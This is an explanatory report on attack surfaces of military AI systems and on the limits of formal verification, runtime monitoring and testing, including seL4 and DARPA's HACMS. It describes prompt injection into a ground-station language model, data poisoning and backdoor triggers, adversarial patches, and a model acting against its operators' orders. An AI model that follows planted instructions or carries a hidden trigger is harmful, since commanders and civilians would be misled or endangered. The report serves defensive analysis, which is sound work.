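# Cyberattacks on military AI systems and what formal verification can do about them

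## The parts of a military AI system, the ways to attack them, and what a proof is

A military AI system is a weapon, sensor or command tool in which some of the behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The trained part, usually a neural network, is called a learned component. Armed forces use learned components to find vehicles in drone footage, guide munitions, coordinate groups of aircraft and summarise intelligence reports. These components run on ordinary computers beside ordinary software, so an adversary can attack them in the same ways as any other computer system, as well as in some ways that work only on learned components.

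Formal verification, one possible defence, is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Engineers have used it for decades in fields such as avionics and cryptography. Unlike testing, which checks only the inputs somebody tried, a proof can cover every possible input. But it covers only what the specification states, and it holds only where the assumptions hold. How much it protects a military AI system depends heavily on which part the attacker targets.

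### A reconnaissance drone and its ground station

For example, an infantry company might send a small drone over a ridge to look for vehicles. A camera feeds images to an object detector, a neural network that draws a box round each object it recognises and adds a label and a confidence score. The detector runs on the mission computer, which also stores the route and selects what to transmit. A separate, simpler machine, the flight controller, keeps the aircraft level and moves it between waypoints using satellite navigation and motion sensors. A radio link carries commands to the drone and sends images and reports back. On the ground, an operator watches a screen, and a language model summarises the drone's reports, together with messages and documents from elsewhere, for the commander.

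This drone is imaginary, but real systems have similar parts. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) collects public data from 2019 to 2024 on military systems with AI functions. The deployed systems it lists include the Ukrainian quadcopter Saker Scout, the Russian Lancet (a drone that crashes into its target) and the American command and targeting system Project Maven. Defense Llama, a language model that Scale AI offers for command, targeting and report synthesis, was at the demonstration stage.

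### Nine points of attack

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can enter it, affect it or extract data from it. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), by a National Academies committee that studied the testing of AI for the US Air Force, starts with the attack surface that every computer has and then adds the parts specific to AI. The committee chose this order because it judged that traditional threats often dominate the new ones.

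Software flaws therefore come first. An error in the code of the mission computer, the flight controller or the ground station may let an outsider run commands, read files or halt the program. An attacker who controls the computer that runs the detector can change the detector's output without having to fool it.

The second point of attack is the radio link. Many drones use MAVLink, a common format for messages between an aircraft and its ground station, and PX4, an open-source autopilot that obeys those messages. On 31 March 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database published an entry on PX4, NVD's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), which it classed as missing authentication for a critical function. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, explains that MAVLink does not require cryptographic authentication by default, so anyone who can reach the interface can send any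 message, including one that opens an interactive command line on the aircraft. The entry rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10 on the older of two scoring scales and 9.3 on the newer. The American cybersecurity agency's advisory, CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), lists the defence industrial base among the affected sectors. The link also carries messages from the drone back to the ground station. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, describes a talk, not a recorded battlefield incident, in which the security researcher Nick Aleks discussed infecting one drone and using it against the ground station or the rest of the swarm, which already trust it.

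The detector's inputs are a third point of attack. An attacker can alter them without touching a computer, because he partly controls the scene in front of the camera. An adversarial input is an input altered on purpose so that a learned component gives a wrong output. In the best-known case, researchers put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier classified it as a speed limit sign. The military version is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern on or near a vehicle.

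False position signals target the flight controller instead. A transmitter on the ground imitates navigation satellites, the receiver computes a wrong position, and the flight controller, working as designed, steers the aircraft to the wrong place. The false signals can also affect which commands the aircraft accepts, because under the rules in MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, a device without its own clock takes the time from its satellite receiver and uses it to decide whether a signed command is recent enough.

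The fifth point is training data. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from or consults, and it can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The National Academies committee points out that in wartime, a force that retrains its detector on fresh footage from the front is training it on scenes the enemy helped to arrange.

Once training ends, the detector is a file of numbers. This model file is the sixth point of attack, since anyone who edits or replaces it can change the drone's behaviour without altering any code.

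Attackers can use the supply chain, the seventh point, to reach several of the others. In late October 2026 Quantum Systems, a German company that supplies drones to Ukraine and the German armed forces, discovered intruders in its network. They had placed malware on the company's internal update server, and the Bundeswehr temporarily grounded its whole fleet of the company's drones, according to *Cyber napad na njemačkog proizvođača dronova* (Federalna, 2026), a Bosnian broadcaster's summary of a report in *Der Spiegel*. *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (Udinmwen, 2026) identified the affected product as the company's Qbase software. Quantum Systems said it had contained the threat and that users ran no risk.

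Drones also crash, and the enemy collects them. A captured drone's hardware holds the detector, the software and often the cryptographic keys. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone selected its own target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), it carried an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to running neural networks. Anyone who recovers such a computer intact can probably read what is stored on it.

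The ninth point is the text that the language model at the ground station reads. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it processes through the same channel. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in that material, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. An intercepted message or a captured document can contain such instructions and so change the summary that the commander sees.

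### The standard taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the most widely used vocabulary for attacks on learned components. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), separates predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, from generative AI, which produces text or images. The drone's detector is predictive and the language model is generative. The main classes of attack are evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and, for generative systems, misuse.

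Evasion changes the input to a finished model so that the output is wrong. The attacker does not need to know how the model works. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods succeed by querying the model, typically fewer than 1,000 times, and that an attack built on a substitute model often works on the real one. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. In the drone's case, the training data could show an enemy which sites an air force had photographed. In model extraction, the attacker can use queries alone to build a copy that performs about as well as the original, though not an exact one, and then practise evasion on it. Misuse means getting round the restrictions an owner has placed on a generative model, for instance by phrasing a forbidden request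 so that the model answers it.

Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity. Their classes cover roughly half of the nine points on the drone.

| Point of attack | What the attacker controls | Class in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Code on any of the computers | None: ordinary cybersecurity |
| Radio link | Messages to and from the drone | None: ordinary cybersecurity |
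| Inputs to the detector | The scene before the camera | Evasion |
| False position signals | What the navigation receiver picks up | None: ordinary electronic warfare |
| Training data | Images or labels | Poisoning |
| Model file | The network's stored numbers | Poisoning |
| Supply chain | A supplier's code, data or model | Poisoning where it alters a learned component |
| Captured drone | Hardware, keys and the stored model | Privacy, as far as model and training data go |
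| Documents for the language model | Text that the model reads | Prompt injection, with various goals |

Theft or leakage gives someone else a copy of the model that works for them much as it does for its owner. Loss of control means that the owner's own copy acts against the orders of the people responsible for it, because of either an attack or its training. Encryption and access control can prevent theft, but they do not ensure that the model follows orders.

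The taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they know and what they can change. Both belong in a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker can reach, know and change. A white-box attacker knows everything about the AI model, a black-box attacker can at most send it queries, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Which of these an army faces is disputed. The National Academies committee found that existing research considers attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and judged them unlikely to be practical against the protections on deployed Air Force systems. This is a fair criticism of much laboratory work, but it applies better to an aircraft that returns to a guarded base than to a cheap drone that comes down behind enemy lines. Whoever finds the drone may well become a white-box attacker against every other drone with the same detector. The committee also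 acknowledged that attacks developed on more accessible models might transfer to less accessible ones.

Nobody has settled the matter by measurement. DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced its SABER project in March 2025. Its officials warned at the time that there was no way to assess deployed military AI for such weaknesses, according to Military Aerospace's *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). The project was to set up a red team, specialists hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses, for autonomous ground and air vehicles due in service within one to three years.

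### What goes into a proof

A red team can find weaknesses but cannot show that none remain. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* presents formal methods as the alternative to testing software only after it is written. It names two successes: HACMS, a programme that applied these methods to quadcopters, helicopters and cars, and seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs isolated from one another. DARPA calls the resulting vehicles "inherently secure against cyber threats", which, taken literally, is more than any proof can show.

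Formal verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. "The drone executes no command without a valid signature" can be specified this way. Nobody has managed to specify "the detector labels every tank as a tank", because that would take a definition of what a tank looks like in pixels, and engineers train networks because they lack one. Vassilev and colleagues point out that cryptographers often rely on algorithms with security proofs under certain conditions, while the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Research on neural networks has therefore turned to narrower specifications, such as that a label stays the same when the image changes slightly.

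A proof also needs a mathematical description of the system. Logicians call this description a model too, but it is unrelated to a trained model. It may be the program's source code with an exact meaning for each instruction, the machine code, or a simplified diagram of the states the system can be in. The proof applies only to this description, so a real device that differs from it may fail even if the proof is correct.

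The proof is a chain of steps from the description to the specification, in which each step follows by a fixed rule of logic. A person or a program can write the proof. Another program, the checker, then verifies each step, so a reader does not have to trust whoever wrote it.

Every such chain rests on assumptions, for example that the processor carries out instructions as its manual describes and that nobody alters the memory from outside. The threat model determines whether these assumptions are reasonable. One that is safe for a server in a locked room may be reckless for a drone that the enemy can pick up. The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that a proof assumes to be correct without checking. It usually includes the processor, the code that starts the machine and the proof checker, and often the compiler, which translates source code into machine code. Engineers try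 to keep this base small because an error anywhere in it can void the result.

### Three kinds of tool

In theorem proving, a person works out the argument with software that checks every step and fills in the routine ones. Isabelle, Rocq and Lean are well-known examples. They can handle almost any property that mathematics can express, including properties of programs with unlimited numbers of states, but the proofs take skilled labour.

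A model checker works without that guidance. It takes a description of the system as a set of states and moves between them, and examines every state the system can reach. If a state violates the specification, the tool prints the sequence of moves that led there, which engineers find very useful. But a large system can have too many states to check one by one. A system with 10 on-off switches has up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states, and one with 100 has up to about 10³⁰. Much of the skill in model checking is therefore in handling large groups of states at once or simplifying the description without losing the errors.

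Automatic solvers check whether a logical formula has a solution. To verify a program, an engineer uses a tool to generate a formula that means "some input breaks the specification". If the solver shows that no solution exists, the specification holds for every input that the formula covers. If it finds a solution, it has found an input that breaks the specification. The solver may also run out of time or memory and give no answer. Many theorem provers and model checkers use solvers, so the three kinds of tool overlap in practice.

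### A command handler that must reject unsigned messages

A program of a few lines shows the difference between testing and proof. The program is a message handler that runs on a drone's flight controller and receives messages from the radio. The drone and the ground station share a secret 32-byte key. Under the MAVLink protocol, the sender computes a tag for each message by putting the key, the message contents and a timestamp through SHA-256, a hash function that scrambles its input into a fixed-length number, and keeping the first 48 bits. The handler repeats the computation and compares its result with the tag it received.

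```
on receiving message m:
    expected = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + contents of m)
    if tag(m) == expected:
        execute(m)
    else:
        discard(m)
```

The specification requires every message the drone executes to carry the expected tag. An unsigned message has no tag, so a drone that meets the specification never executes one.

A tester might send the handler 1,000 unsigned or badly signed messages and see it discard them all. That is encouraging, but it is a tiny sample. The signature block of a MAVLink message (a link number, the timestamp and the tag) is 13 bytes, or 104 bits, so a single command can arrive with 2¹⁰⁴ different blocks, about 2 × 10³¹. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take more than 600 trillion years for that one command.

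For the proof, let m be any message. If its tag equals the expected one, m has the tag that the specification requires, so the specification is satisfied. If its tag differs, the program takes the second branch and discards m without executing it, which also satisfies the specification. The program therefore meets the specification for every message. The length of the proof depends on the number of paths through the program, which is two, and not on the number of possible messages.

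Real autopilots have more paths. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, signing is off by default, and the autopilot accepts everything if nobody has loaded a key. Even in the strictest mode, it accepts three kinds of message unsigned: the status of the radio, reports of nearby aircraft, and collision warnings. The developers exempt these because they matter for safety and may come from equipment that cannot sign. An attempt to prove the specification above for PX4 would fail because of these exceptions, and a solver would return an unsigned radio status message as the counterexample. Random testing would probably miss them, because MAVLink identifies message types by a 24-bit number, and 1,000 random picks from about 16.8 million values would have roughly a 1 in 5,600 chance of hitting one. A sensible tester would find them by working through the list of defined types, but the solver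 can find a counterexample without that list.

The failed proof also shows how exact a specification has to be. The vulnerability entry that INCIBE reproduces states that once signing is on, the protocol rejects unsigned messages. That description is good enough for administrators, but it is false as a specification of PX4. A true specification has to name the three exceptions and require both a loaded key and the strict mode. It would then permit a forged collision warning. A prover cannot decide whether the drone should react to such a warning, so engineers have to.

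Suppose the simple handler is running, with its proof complete, and the enemy has shot down one of the drones. PX4 keeps the signing key in a file on the memory card, and anyone who holds the card can read it. With the key, the enemy can compute the correct tag for any command, instead of guessing a 48-bit tag with about a one in 280 trillion chance of success. The handler finds that the tag matches and executes the command, as the specification allows. The proof is still correct, but the specification covers only tags. A correct tag shows that the sender is legitimate only if nobody but the ground station and the drone holds the key, and that is an assumption outside the program.

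The same gap exists when someone records a command and transmits it again later, because the command's tag is still genuine. Ruling this out requires another specification, about timestamps, and a proof that the system meets it would assume a reliable clock, which on some drones depends on the satellite receiver for the time.

The harm from a stolen key depends on how the unit manages its keys. If every drone carries the same key, a single wreck exposes them all, so giving each drone its own key limits the loss to one aircraft. Replacing keys takes time because PX4 accepts a new key only over a USB cable. This stops an attacker from changing the key by radio, but someone has to plug in each drone.

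## Four views of what proof can do

Specialists disagree about which part of a military AI system is worth formally verifying. DARPA and its allies in Washington want to verify as much of the ordinary software as possible. Some computer scientists also want to prove properties of the neural network. Many aerospace engineers would leave the network unverified and put a small verified monitor around it. Safety engineers and test specialists rely mainly on testing and attacking the complete system, because they doubt that anyone can write down what matters most about AI. A single drone could combine all four approaches, so the dispute is mostly about which to rely on.

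### Prove the software

The case for proving software starts with coding errors, to which DARPA's *Ushering in the new era of cyber resilience* (2025) traces the vast majority of software vulnerabilities. It traces nearly 80% of the vulnerabilities in CVE, the main public catalogue, to components such as parsers, which turn incoming data into a form a program can use. The drone needs one parser for radio messages and another for image files, and an attacker can reach either by sending data. The figure counts known flaws rather than break-ins, but removing a flaw still prevents attackers from using it.

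DARPA argues that military systems remain inherently vulnerable after thirty years of virus scanning, patching and intrusion detection. Its SafeDocs programme produced tools that generate parsers from a precise description of the data format, so nobody has to write them by hand in C, where a small mistake can expose the computer's memory.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) wrote that until recently nobody could verify software complex enough to be useful, and that the seL4 kernel had changed this. Its designers proved the kernel's code correct, which rules out entire families of memory errors. They also proved isolation, the guarantee that a program in one compartment can affect or read another only through permitted channels. With isolation, engineers don't have to prove all the software correct. If the drone's image software sits in its own compartment, an error there cannot expose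 the radio keys. In DARPA's HACMS programme, a red team that started inside a helicopter's camera compartment failed to get out of it.

Compilers allow a direct comparison of verified and unverified code. The National Academies' *Assurance* (2025), a chapter from a study of defence software, describes CompCert, a compiler whose translation steps have machine-checked proofs. In 2011 researchers published results from CSmith, a tool that generates small random programs, runs them through several compilers and looks for disagreements. Mainstream compilers had hundreds of errors. In CompCert the researchers found very few, and every one was in the front end, which nobody had yet verified. They then used about six years of processor time to test a newer version of CompCert and found no case in which it produced wrong code. According to the committee, nobody has yet found a bug in the verified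 parts, which is what advocates of proof would predict.

In its report on the 2026 defence bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee told the Secretary of Defense to draw up a strategy for moving DARPA's research into production. The committee's reason, as quoted in a set of Pentagon slides, *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), was that formal methods "can be used to prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities".

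Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring, who worked on technology security at the White House from 2022 to 2025, want proof for the AI itself. In Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025), they argue that testing was good enough for a jet engine, which can fail in a limited number of ways, but not for a system that learns and adapts while an enemy looks for its blind spots. They compare software to a chain. A tester checks the links one at a time and is more likely to miss a weak one as the chain grows. A prover states what the links are made of and how much force they must bear, then shows that the first link holds and that whenever one link holds, so does the next. This proves that a chain of any length holds. The method is called induction, and it suits software well. If a program starts in a safe state, and no possible message can make a safe program unsafe, then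 it stays safe however many messages arrive.

Rajan and Ring give the example of an air defence system in the Taiwan Strait that has seconds to classify an incoming missile. If China can corrupt the sensor data through an undiscovered flaw, it can disable the system at the moment Taiwan needs it. They add that the United States has a particular need for proof because it buys from an open and fragmented supply chain, whereas the Chinese government can gain confidence by inspecting every line of its own suppliers' code. They want proof behind every system the defence community builds, and they expect it to hold under conditions "not yet imagined".

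### Prove properties of the network

Verified software runs a badly trained detector exactly as it runs a good one. Researchers including Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, Zico Kolter and Taylor Johnson therefore work on proofs about the network itself. A trained network, though very large, is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds, so a solver can analyze it as it would any other program.

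Nobody can define a tank in pixels, so these researchers aim for certified robustness, a proof that a model's output stays the same for every input change within a stated limit. If an attacker can brighten or darken each pixel of a 100 by 100 grey image by up to two levels out of 256, each pixel has five possible values, and there are 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10⁶⁹⁹⁰. A proof can treat them all as one set, including attacks within the limit that nobody has invented yet. Without such proofs, researchers tend to publish a defence, see somebody break it and start again.

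Some networks have inputs that people can describe directly. A collision-avoidance network might receive another aircraft's distance, bearing and speed, so an engineer can require that it never advises flying straight on when the other aircraft is close ahead. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised and Johnson attended, lists several ways to write such requirements. One is to define a set of safe states, such as those in which a quadrotor does not hit the ceiling. Another is to use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always, eventually or never happen.

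The workshop's participants also wanted engineers to train networks for safety as well as accuracy. This is probably the most promising part of the case, because engineers can train a network to be easier to certify, much as programmers write software with the proof in mind.

### Put a verified monitor around the network

In runtime assurance, a simple verified monitor overrides an unverified controller before the controller breaks a safety limit. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. The method is familiar in aerospace, where Kerianne Hobbs of the US Air Force Research Laboratory is among those who apply it to autonomous aircraft. The unverified controller proposes each command, and the monitor checks whether the aircraft could still reach a safe state after carrying it out. If not, a simple backup controller takes over.

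Suppose the drone must not cross a boundary. It never flies faster than 15 metres a second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared, so it needs at most 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the drone covers at most 1.5 metres between checks. The monitor lets the network fly while the boundary is more than 39 metres away, and otherwise makes the drone brake. If the distance exceeds 39 metres at one check, it still exceeds 37.5 metres at the next, so a drone that starts far enough away always has room to stop. Rajan and Ring describe the same induction.

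That proof does not depend on the network, so it stays valid whether the network has a thousand parameters or a hundred billion, and even if its owners retrain it every week. The monitor checks only the aircraft's state and the proposed command, so the cause of a dangerous command, such as poor training data, an adversarial patch or a backdoor, does not matter. This strongly appeals to an armed force that expects attacks it cannot foresee.

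The approach also fits how regulators already think about flight. *Science of Safe AI* notes that control engineers have long defined safety as staying inside a safe set of states. Learned controllers make this definition harder to apply because they are hard to verify. With a monitor, engineers can keep the definition and apply it to the aircraft as a whole.

### Test and attack the whole system

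Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who worked on nuclear, defence and aviation systems before joining OpenAI, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, she describes military targeting as a series of flawed models that feed into one another. If three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time. Khlaaf puts the baseline accuracy of some of these systems at 30 to 60%. She recalls a case that the Associated Press uncovered, in which a language model that Israeli forces used on intercepted Arabic confused "payment" with "payload", and people ended up on a target list. Somebody caught the mistake. It involved no coding error, and no one has a formal specification of a correct translation to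 check the model against.

Khlaaf mainly objects to the standards to which armies hold such systems. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies have adopted the terms of safety engineering but stripped them of their meaning. A safety case, for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one defined environment. It shows that the system meets a risk threshold that society has already set. Google DeepMind's safety framework, they write, treats the safety case as a way to arrive at that threshold. Similarly, "red-teaming" in security meant staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation could detect it and respond, but in AI it often means prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting the model.

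Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to face the more rigorous tests that armies already apply to other equipment: verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks that it serves its purpose where soldiers will use it. They point out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and that no test exists for vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a language model's score on puzzles is little evidence of whether it can find targets.

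They also want numerical limits on failure rates. Engineers grade protective functions by safety integrity levels. The lowest level allows a function to fail in 1 to 10% of the cases in which it is needed, and the highest in no more than 0.01%. Testers can use such a limit to work out how many trials they need. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 0.01% of the time, they need about 30,000 realistic trials without a single failure, so a few hundred are far too few. The AI Now Institute considers the present evidence so thin that it supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until better evidence is available.

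The National Academies committee on Air Force testing reached a milder conclusion for different reasons. Models do badly on data unlike their training data, and they cannot reliably detect when this is happening. A detector trained without any images from freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold, and a software update to a camera can shift the data enough to matter. The committee therefore recommended red-teaming in the older sense that Khlaaf defends, in which teams imitate a real adversary, with the findings fed back into training and testing. Because testers cannot try every possible backdoor trigger, it also wanted monitors that watch for falling performance, and simulated attacks to check that the monitors detect it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US defence department, likewise warns that organisations used to predictable software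 may be unprepared for AI, and proposes that assurance continue for as long as a system is in service.

People who hold this view worry that armies are doing less testing as they adopt more AI. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had cut its operational test office in half (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also finds that adoption is outpacing the testing that lawful use depends on. According to War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but assigned no office or money to it. The memorandum also ordered the deployment of new models within a month.

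### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

AI safety researchers also argue publicly about whether anyone can specify what matters about AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Barrett, 2024) proposed giving AI systems quantitative guarantees about their effects on the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

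Andrew Dickson replied in 2024 with the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson's main objection is to the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology do not come with complete sets of symbolic rules, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees. In Dickson's view, engineers who build real systems have known this for decades, and the advocates have mostly overlooked it. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) was less critical in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which expressed a liking for formal verification and favoured a mixture of approaches, but objected to papers that "substantially over-claim".

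*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers both critics. It defends only that approach, not every use of formal methods in AI safety. Dickson had described the advocates as believing in proofs that guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who is not one of the paper's co-authors, replied that the paper lets the specification contain probabilities. A drone's specification might require that the chance of leaving its permitted area stay below one in a million per flight. That is a much more reasonable promise, but the number is only as reliable as the model of wind, sensors and engines used to calculate it.

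The defenders also rely on approximation. A world model need not be exact if it includes everything that could really happen, along with some things that could not, because a proof that covers the larger set also covers the real one. But the set may grow so large that the proof is useless. If the model allows for a hurricane on every flight, no drone that takes off can be proved to stay inside its area. In the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic called the hope of useful approximations "risible". The same critic thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anybody who really had a guarantee. Another commenter considered most of the programme premature but wanted to keep the part about securing ordinary software, which is roughly where DARPA starts.

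None of this was about weapons. War makes Dickson's objection more serious, though, because an enemy will work to make the world model wrong.

### Where the four views part

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether verified code can withstand skilled attackers with time and a motive. CSmith's results cannot settle this, because it generated its programs at random, whereas an attacker picks the input most likely to do damage. If verified code cannot withstand such attackers, the case for proving software correct is much weaker.

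Even when code is proved correct, the proof may rest on assumptions that fail. The 2025 National Academies chapter gives the example of a provably correct encryption program whose key an attacker can work out from how long the program takes to run. Advocates would answer that engineers can add timing to the model used in the proof. Sceptics expect the next attack to use something else that the model leaves out.

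For neural networks, the argument is about what to specify. *Science of Safe AI* concedes that much robustness research uses narrow and artificial threat models, in which the attacker changes every pixel slightly, while real images change because of rain, fog or something a person has put in the scene. Verification researchers must describe such changes mathematically to meet this objection, but the workshop found that formal tools often cannot handle such properties.

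Corrupted training data raises a different doubt, because a robustness certificate shows that the detector's answer stays the same, not that it is right. If an enemy has corrupted the data so that the detector classifies a certain launcher as a lorry, a proof may only confirm that it will keep doing so. The testers would look for the error in operation, and the monitor's designers would try to limit the damage.

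But a monitor also needs reliable information. The monitor in the example depends on the drone's position reading, which false satellite signals can change. It also cannot tell whether the object in the detector's box is a tank, and *Science of Safe AI* names this lack of ground truth as the chief limit on monitoring. So if an attacker fools the detector, the monitor may well keep the drone inside its boundary but still let it attack the wrong vehicle there.

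Shull says the belief that formal methods cost too much and take too long is one of the misconceptions holding back their adoption. The National Academies chapter calls formal methods the gold standard, but warns that proofs take substantial effort, that few engineers know how to build them, and that they are hard to apply to old code.

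## Verified software against human attackers

The best evidence on whether verified code can withstand skilled attackers comes from DARPA's HACMS program, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Researchers rebuilt the software of a quadcopter and a helicopter, and professional hackers tried to break into both aircraft before and after the rebuild. The rebuilt aircraft relied on the seL4 kernel for isolation.

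### How seL4 keeps programs apart

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and gives other programs memory, processor time and access to devices. An attacker who takes over the kernel controls the computer. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a mainstream operating system of 20 million lines would contain 20,000 to 60,000 bugs. seL4 has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines because its designers moved everything they could out of the kernel, including file systems, networking and device drivers, which run as ordinary programs without the kernel's full control of the hardware.

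A program on seL4 can act on something outside itself only if it holds a capability for it. A capability combines a reference to one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, with a list of what the holder may do with it. The kernel stores the capabilities, so programs cannot forge them. On the reconnaissance drone, the detector might hold capabilities for its own memory and one for sending messages to the mission manager, the program that decides what the drone does next. It would hold none for the memory that contains the radio keys, so it could not even refer to them in a request. A program can pass on a capability with the same rights or fewer, and the owner can revoke it.

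Mainstream systems instead attach a list of permitted users to each object. This leaves them open to confused deputy attacks, in which an attacker who isn't allowed to change a file tricks a privileged service into changing it. The system allows the change because the service is on the file's list. On a capability system, the service can use the capability sent with the request, and an attacker who has no capability for the file can't send one.

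### From the specification to the binary

All of this depends on the kernel's code being correct. The seL4 developers wrote an abstract specification, which defines what the kernel must do in response to every request, and used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that the C code never does anything else. They finished this proof, called a proof of functional correctness, on 29 July 2009. But the compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably some bugs. A second set of tools therefore proves that the compiled program, called the binary, behaves the same way as the C code, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base.

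A correct implementation of a bad specification is still bad, so the developers also proved security properties of the specification itself. Let B, C and S be the sets of behaviours that the binary, the C code and the specification allow, and let P be the set of behaviours that satisfy a security property. The proofs then establish

B ⊆ C ⊆ S ⊆ P

and therefore B ⊆ P, so the binary satisfies the property. The advantage is that the security argument deals only with the specification, which is much simpler than the code. (Properties about secrecy need a stricter version of this argument, because they compare pairs of runs.)

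Engineers who use seL4 write a policy that lists which components may read, change or send messages to which others. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the kernel's developers, explains two theorems about such policies. Authority confinement means that no sequence of actions can give a component more authority than the policy allows. Integrity means that a component can change only what the policy lets it change, even if an attacker wrote all of its code. If the detector's only outside right is to send messages to the mission manager, then outside its own memory it can change at most the manager's message buffer and the record of whether the manager is waiting for a message.

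Confidentiality means that a component cannot get information about another without permission. Suppose the drone flies the same mission twice with different radio keys. If the policy gives the detector no access to the keys, directly or through another program, the detector must receive exactly the same information both times. The proof covers leaks through the kernel's own stored data, but not through how long operations take.

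Availability means that one program cannot use up resources that belong to another. In seL4, unusually, a program that creates a thread must give the kernel some of its own memory to hold the thread's record, so a hijacked detector that creates threads endlessly exhausts only its own supply. For processor time, a newer version of seL4 lets engineers set budgets. A detector limited to 2 microseconds in every 10 can take at most 20% of the processor, which leaves plenty for a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds in every 100. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, this version now has a functional correctness proof on RISC-V processors, and the verification company Proofcraft will adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm.

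The proofs differ between processors, so a drone builder's choice of processor affects what has been proven. In 2026 Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, the family that includes most small computers for neural networks. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the board for that version as the Nvidia Jetson TX2, an older relative of the Jetson Orin that the Molniya drone carried. The proofs cover only one processor core. They also assume that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly work correctly, and developers have since found flaws in these unproven parts.

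### Rebuilding the two aircraft

The HACMS red team began with the original software and had six weeks with each vehicle. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the aircraft. The team also attacked Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter nearly ten metres long that weighs about two tonnes. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team compromised it within an hour through configuration and memory faults in components from other companies. The team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

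Like the imaginary reconnaissance drone, both aircraft have separate flight and mission computers, and the mission computer also handles the radio link. The researchers first described the software in AADL, a language for specifying a system's components and the connections between them. They then gave components assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. A tool called AGREE checks that the contracts together imply the requirements for the whole system.

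The Little Bird's handling of commands is a good example. The helicopter uses STANAG 4586, a NATO standard that lets any compliant ground station control any compliant drone, with numbered levels of control. A station at level 3 may operate the camera, but only one at level 4 may steer. The requirement is that no navigation command reaches the flight computer unless it comes from an authenticated station at level 4. In simplified form, the contracts in Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) work like this:

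| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Nothing about incoming messages | It forwards a message only if the message decrypts and passes authentication |
| Control level | Every message it receives has passed authentication | It forwards a navigation command only if the station is at level 4 |
| Input | Every navigation command it receives has passed both checks | It sends the flight computer only navigation commands that it received |

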